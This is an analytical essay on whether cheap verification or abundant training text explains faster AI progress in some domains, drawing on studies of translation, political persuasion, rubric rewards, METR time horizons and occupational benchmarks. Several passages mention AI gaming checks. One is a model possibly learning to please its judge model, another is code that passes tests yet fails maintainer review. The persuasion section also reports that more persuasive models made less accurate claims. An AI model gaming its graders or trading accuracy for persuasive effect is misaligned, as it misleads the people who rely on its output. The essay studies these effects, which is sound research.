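Translation has no exact verifier either, since most sentences have many good translations. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and chrF measure how closely the wording matches a human reference translation, so they can penalise a good translation that uses different words. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from an annual competition between translation systems, notes that such scores have repeatedly matched human judgement poorly. Human evaluation is the standard, but *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes it as expensive and slow, and as subjective because evaluators differ in skill, training and leniency.

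Models nevertheless translate well between widely written languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the main report of a translation competition, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", which suggests that older tests had become too easy for the best systems.

The differences between languages favour the data account. Checking a translation takes a careful reading by somebody who knows both languages, whether the translation is into German or a rarely written language. If models do much better in German, the amount of text is therefore a more likely reason than the difficulty of checking. Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues tested models in 30 languages on translation and four other kinds of problem, and found substantial variation between languages (*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared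 Task*). A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* reports that multilingual tests tend to overestimate how well models do in languages with little text, because of which languages the tests include. The real gap may therefore be larger than those tests show.

However, translations are somewhat harder to check in some languages than in others. Qualified readers are harder to find for rare languages, and models are poor judges of languages for which they had little training text. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other on some tasks, but agreement varied a lot between language pairs. A shortage of text can therefore weaken both machine translation and automatic checks of its quality.

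Abundant text may not fully explain the strong results in machine translation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that developers may have used model judges to optimise their systems. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on different amounts of text in a rare language, without any reward, and have people judge the translations.

Specialised translation offers limited evidence that focused training helps. In FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), teams corrected English–Turkish translations of scientific texts using a glossary. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-5.2. Models still remained well behind human experts at following expert terminology, even though a program can partly check this by looking for the required terms.

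### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than literary quality. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model for about nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This method gives a continuous score of the kind Wei recommends, but each score takes minutes of a person's time, and people change their minds for many reasons.

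One experiment varied examples and checking separately, much like the invented example of four models. The researchers used two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, that they had already trained for conversation. They tested the value of examples by fine-tuning the models on 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment. To test the value of checking, they trained a reward model on 56,283 other conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's view. The system then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

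The reward model added 2.32 points to the average change in opinion, while the examples added 0.26, which could easily be chance. The two showed no sign of interacting. With the reward model, the small Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

So an imperfect, learned check was more useful than examples to imitate. But the examples came from AI conversations, so they may have contained little that the models couldn't already do. The reward model had also learned from six times as many conversations. It selected replies without changing the persuader's weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would learn from such a reward. With commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that those models' replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose between.

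The reward model predicted only changes in opinion, so it did not check whether the models' claims were accurate. Across the experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

By 2026, leading models could beat very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with people who had prepared and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters among them, who included four world champions, had also chosen the topics.

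| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public, with a smaller prize | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

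The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. The AI also made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. The data account can explain the information, since models learn most of their facts from text, but neither account explains the speed.

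Earlier evidence suggests that training on checkable problems did little to make models more persuasive. When OpenAI tested the o1 family, it placed both GPT-4o and the o1 models at around the 80th to 90th percentile of humans in persuasive argument. The same training had raised scores in contest mathematics severalfold. A modest improvement in persuasion could go undetected within such a broad percentile range, but not one as large as the gain in mathematics.

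### Rubrics as partial checks

A reward model sits somewhere between an exact verifier and a person's opinion. Developers can also use a rubric, which is a list of specific things that a good answer to a particular question should contain. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model checks each item, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

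Here k is the number of items, cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the item's weight. The researchers gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common mistakes to avoid 0.9. Suppose a medical question has one item of each type, and an answer meets all but the important one, which was to say when to see a doctor. The answer's reward is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. With only one item, such as whether the final answer matches a key, the formula becomes ordinary RLVR.

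Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions in several ways and tested it on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. In their most successful method, the judge gives one overall rating based on the whole rubric instead of adding up scores for individual items.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
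| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Building checks from reference answers worked much better than training models to copy expert answers. *SWE-RL* had found the same for human software patches. Human text was still important, because rubrics written without a reference answer were hardly better than simply comparing a model's output with a reference answer. The checks improved when they contained more expert knowledge.

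The size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini gave both the training rewards and the final scores, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The training questions also came from the same benchmark as the test. On GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions have exact answers, a separate model trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than one trained on overall ratings. The corresponding gain on HealthBench was 31%, so much of the benefit may be specific to answers that a judge scores against a rubric.

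Researchers have since combined rubrics with exact checks. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work that used verifiers for questions with one answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results from using both than from either alone. Other researchers have used rubrics in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also cites methods for creative writing, including Writing-Zero.

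Fiction will probably be harder to grade with rubrics than medicine. Many qualities of a good medical answer are facts or warnings that somebody can list in advance. A rubric can check whether a story has a first-person narrator or avoids a stock ending, but it is much harder to list what makes a narrator's voice convincing. Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic rubric for every question worked worse than rubrics written for each question, so a person or a model has to work out what matters in each case.

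### Poor measurement or poor text

Poor measurement explains part of why these domains appear to lag behind code, which gives the data account a partial defense. General readers already preferred prose from 2024 models to human writing, while expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, so the apparent lag depends on who is judging. In persuasion, where the outcome is measurable, models now beat experts. But poor measurement can't explain why people who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o saw a large improvement in code and none in personal writing. The expert readers of fiction also agreed with one another far more often than chance would predict, so they weren't merely guessing.

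A better defence of the data account is that most prose on the web is poor material for training a model to write excellent prose. Karpathy told Patel that the average example in a training set is "extremely terrible", full of errors and nonsense. A model that learns to match the average will write average prose. The fiction study found that a few million well-chosen tokens made a large difference, and DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-CC-Math had similarly large gains from better selection and cleaning of mathematical text.

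Choosing good text also requires a check, and there is no quick way to find the best stories on the web. Chakrabarty and colleagues could use famous authors because editors, critics and prize juries had already selected them over many years. Good prose is scarce as data partly because recognising it takes a lot of effort. Beckett made the same argument about good decisions in production engineering.

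These cases show that a model can reach expert level without an exact verifier, since models have done so in persuasion and in short imitations of literary authors. They also rule out the strong version of the data account, if "data" means the quantity of text. Models trained on vast amounts of prose still lost to human writers in about three quarters of expert judgements until researchers trained them on carefully chosen books. It is harder to say how much slower progress has been than in code, because no series of comparable human judgements tracks fiction or persuasion from 2021 to 2026 as test scores track programming.

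## Comparisons across many domains and occupations

Fortran, Lean and fiction each have peculiarities that could explain how quickly models improve at them. Comparing many domains could average these out, but this requires measuring progress in all of them on a common scale.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the results:

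p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks, β is roughly 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon should complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

Those tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extends the method to existing benchmarks in other fields. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to somewhat over 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, which put models about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved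 much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

These results seem to fit the idea that the amount of available text determines how well models perform in a domain, while verifiers determine how fast they improve. But nearly all of the benchmarks are easy to score, which METR says also makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The verification account does predict similar growth across such benchmarks, but comparing them can't show what happens when verification is hard, because they hardly differ in how hard they are to verify.

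Driving comes closest to being an exception, because a car can't practise the same stretch of real traffic thousands of times, as Karpathy's conditions require. But it is a poor test, because METR had to rely on surveys and tracking apps for the distance between human interventions, and it thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Tesla's software also isn't a language model, so the amount of text about driving may not affect its performance.

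### Why computer use lagged

OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, consists of simple tasks on a desktop computer, and a program checks the results. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, May 2025) reported that people succeeded at about 73% of these tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI system succeeded at 42.5%. On METR's software tasks, the best models succeeded about half the time at tasks that took people an hour. A computer can check both kinds of work, so verification cost doesn't explain the gap between them.

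Scarce data might explain why AI has progressed more slowly at operating software than at writing programs and essays. People publish finished programs and essays, but they rarely publish recordings of their screens, clicks and keystrokes. Developers evidently want such recordings. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites a report that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents. But start-ups also build virtual workplaces where models can practise, so if models later improve at operating software, the recordings may not be the reason.

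Poor visual perception is another possible cause. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, even where the model had planned the right steps. More recordings of people clicking might have fixed this, but so might better image processing. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because models were also far behind on WebArena, where they can read the underlying text of a web page.

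Ho expected OSWorld scores to exceed 85% by the end of 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* showed the model sending emails and scheduling a calendar event by reading screenshots and clicking on coordinates. OpenAI attributed the improvement in computer use to better visual perception. The supporting evidence is modest, as the model scored 81.2% on MMMU-Pro, a general test of visual understanding, compared with 79.5% for GPT-5.2. Better perception also does not favour either data abundance or verification cost as the explanation, because it could have come from more images or from practice with a verifier.

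### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Using a desktop and writing a program differ in many ways besides the amount of text about them. METR has made a more controlled comparison by judging the same programs by two standards, only one of which a computer can check.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

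METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers five models and uses better judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for strictness and chance. The corrected rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores.

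Models unsurprisingly pass tests more often than they satisfy maintainers, because a change has to meet more conditions to satisfy a maintainer. Their rates of improvement are more informative. If verifiers drive progress, models should improve faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers, even though they learned both from the same programming text. Test scores did rise faster than approval rates, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approval rates rose faster than test scores.

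METR therefore treats the difference in rates as weak evidence. According to METR, the main advance from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was better code quality, which the tests don't measure. Anthropic may have trained the newer model with a reward for style or on better examples, or the model may have become better at programming in general.

### Progress in other occupations

Most professional work has no equivalent of a test suite. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. The tasks call for products such as spreadsheets, slides and legal or medical documents. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, which is very slow by the standards of reinforcement learning.

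Progress was nonetheless fast. The win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* then reported that the new model matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI built the benchmark and reported its own model's score, but a gain of this size is still hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve quickly only where exact checks exist.

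A defender of the verification account could reply that much of this work has checkable parts, such as the calculations in a spreadsheet, and that training on mathematics and code may also make models more careful in other work. Some of the gain may also have been fairly superficial. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its formatting and accuracy more rigorously, and let it choose the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by five percentage points without further training.

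GDPval's differences between occupations are harder to interpret. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but all models did badly in some other sectors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of the time on tasks that called for plain text, but 45% on those that called for Excel files and 48% on those that called for PowerPoint files. A simple version of the data account would predict the opposite, since models train mainly on text. But the gap may also reflect differences between the occupations that produce plain text and those that produce slides, as well as Claude's particular strength in layout.

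Testing whether models improved faster in occupations with checkable work requires comparing successive models within each occupation. The public part of GDPval is too small for this. It has five tasks per occupation, and the main comparison used nine judgements per task for each model, so each score depends on 45 judgements. For a score near 50%, the standard error would be about 7 points if the judgements were independent, and about 22 points if the nine judgements on each task always agreed. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks and brings the total to 80 occupations, but there are so few tasks per occupation that the scores are still noisy.

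*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested many more kinds of work. It drew 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and divided examples of them among 41 models. Workers with relevant experience judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Like GDPval, the study is evidence of broad improvement in work that only people can judge.

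Average success was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%. Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks with a substantial text component, so a repair worker's task might be to write up a fault rather than fix it. Lawyers may also be stricter judges. Both could help explain why law scored lowest despite its enormous written record, a result that otherwise seems to count against the data account. The figures also measure average performance across all the models, not the rate of progress.

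### Rating tasks by how well AI could learn them

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to predict which jobs AI will learn from the features that make reinforcement learning work. They had a language model rate 17,951 O\*NET tasks. It first decided whether a task needs a physical body, which gave 43.9% of the tasks a score of zero. It rated each of the others from 1 to 10 on eight features:

- how reliably somebody can verify the result;
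- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting;
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form;
- how similar one instance of the task is to the next;
- how few decisions have to follow one another;
- how often and how specifically feedback arrives;
- how easily software can operate the necessary tools;
- whether the work leaves a product that somebody can grade.

If the average rating is S, the task's score is 100 × (S − 1) / 9, so an average of 5.5 gives a score of 50. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average, 56.1, and construction had the lowest, 7.6.

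The researchers compared their index with an earlier one by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. The two had a correlation of 0.91 across all occupations, largely because both give physical work low scores. For tasks that don't need a body, the correlation was only 0.38. Power plant operators and railroad conductors ranked much higher on the new index because instruments quickly show whether their decisions were right. Musicians and chief executives ranked much lower.

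Power plant operation is a useful case because the two explanations probably lead to different predictions about it. The work gives clear feedback but produces little text, so the verification account predicts that AI will learn it soon once developers build a simulator, while the data account does not. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet tested their rankings against actual automation, which they list as a next step.

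The index also assumes much of the verification account in its design. The instructions to the language model state that reinforcement learning is most effective on tasks with verifiable outcomes. They also tell it to assume a trained model with broad knowledge of language, code and the world, which largely removes differences in pretraining exposure from the ratings. High scores for programmers are therefore not evidence that verification made AI good at programming.

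Three language models from different companies ranked occupations almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96, so the ratings were at least repeatable. But such models have learned from much of the same text, so they could make the same mistakes about what, for example, a railroad conductor does.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) uses ratings of O\*NET tasks to measure how much of each occupation involves carrying out work rather than evaluating it. It finds that employment grew more slowly in office occupations that involve more carrying out, but this had been true since 2012 and the trend did not shift after 2022. Employment also depends on wages, demand and other factors, so it is a poor guide to which tasks AI learned fastest. Changes in GDPval scores would be a better outcome to predict, but no published study seems to have compared them with ratings of verifiability.

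### Puzzles that are meant to be new

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a direct test. The ARC Prize Foundation released this successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. A program can check whether the player has won. Text from the web should be of little help, because the foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for verified scores.

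The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard harness, the software through which a model plays. Such rapid progress on tasks that are easy to check and absent from the web favours the verification account, and is strong evidence against the view that a model needs abundant human text about a task to learn it.

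Synthetic practice may have replaced the missing text. A developer can write similar games, or generate thousands with a program, and train a model on them. If the model learned by playing and receiving a score, the new data came from a verifier, as the verification account proposes. If it learned by imitating recordings of people playing, the data account would explain more of the progress. Outsiders can't tell which happened, or whether either did, without knowing what OpenAI and Anthropic trained on. An exact check wasn't enough for the much smaller models trained on Guru, which did badly on the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

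Part of the score is also unrelated to training. Astra, with the same weights, scored 99.9% on the same day in a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

The choice of benchmarks can also distort comparisons. METR considered adding ARC-AGI to its comparison of time horizons, but cautioned that people had designed some visual puzzles to be harder for AI than for humans. Models score near zero at first on a benchmark built around what they can't yet do, so their scores have more room to rise than on one built around ordinary work. Such a benchmark also attracts developers who want to beat it.

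### The missing regression

With a common measure of progress, researchers could estimate how much each factor matters from an equation such as

G = a + b₁V + b₂X + b₃VX + b₄I + b₅S + error.

G is a domain's improvement over a fixed period, V is how easy its work is to verify, X is its pretraining exposure, I is how much laboratories invested in it, and S is its starting score. The coefficient b₃ measures the interaction between X and V, and including I accounts for laboratory spending on both text and verifiers.

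METR's nine benchmarks would be far too few to estimate the equation's six coefficients. The factors are also correlated. If V and X had a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else were correlated with them, the variance of their estimated effects would be about 5.3 times as large, or 1/(1 − 0.9²), as if they were unrelated, so researchers would need roughly five times as many domains for the same precision. The eight features in the index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have this problem too. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of their variation, so it would be hard to separate the effect of easy verification from that of, say, frequent feedback.

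Measuring G on a common scale may be even harder. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. With a curve that flat, a rise from 60% to 70% is equivalent to handling tasks about 43 times as long at the same success rate. This is why they report that the length of tasks that models could handle doubled every 2.7 months, although the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 points a year. With the slope METR found for software, the same ten-point rise would be equivalent to handling tasks only 1.7 times as long. METR left benchmarks with very flat curves out of its main comparison for this reason. Even a single benchmark can have more than one scale. Epoch AI notes that GDPval's public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate that includes ties.

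Researchers could measure V instead of asking a language model to estimate it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests how accurately models judge answers to various kinds of problems. Contest mathematics and sudoku were easier to verify, relative to how hard they were to solve, than some other tasks. But models were generally better at verifying the tasks they were better at solving, so this measure partly reflects the ability that the regression is supposed to explain.

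The shortage of cases may be the easiest defect to fix. Mertens and colleagues have success rates for older and newer models on thousands of O\*NET tasks, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published ratings for tasks from the same catalogue. A researcher could join the two datasets to test whether success rates rose more between 2024 and 2025 on tasks with higher verification ratings. That would still leave out pretraining exposure. Counting how often each task appears in an open collection of web text would give a rough substitute, but the leading laboratories' training text and their spending on each kind of work are private.
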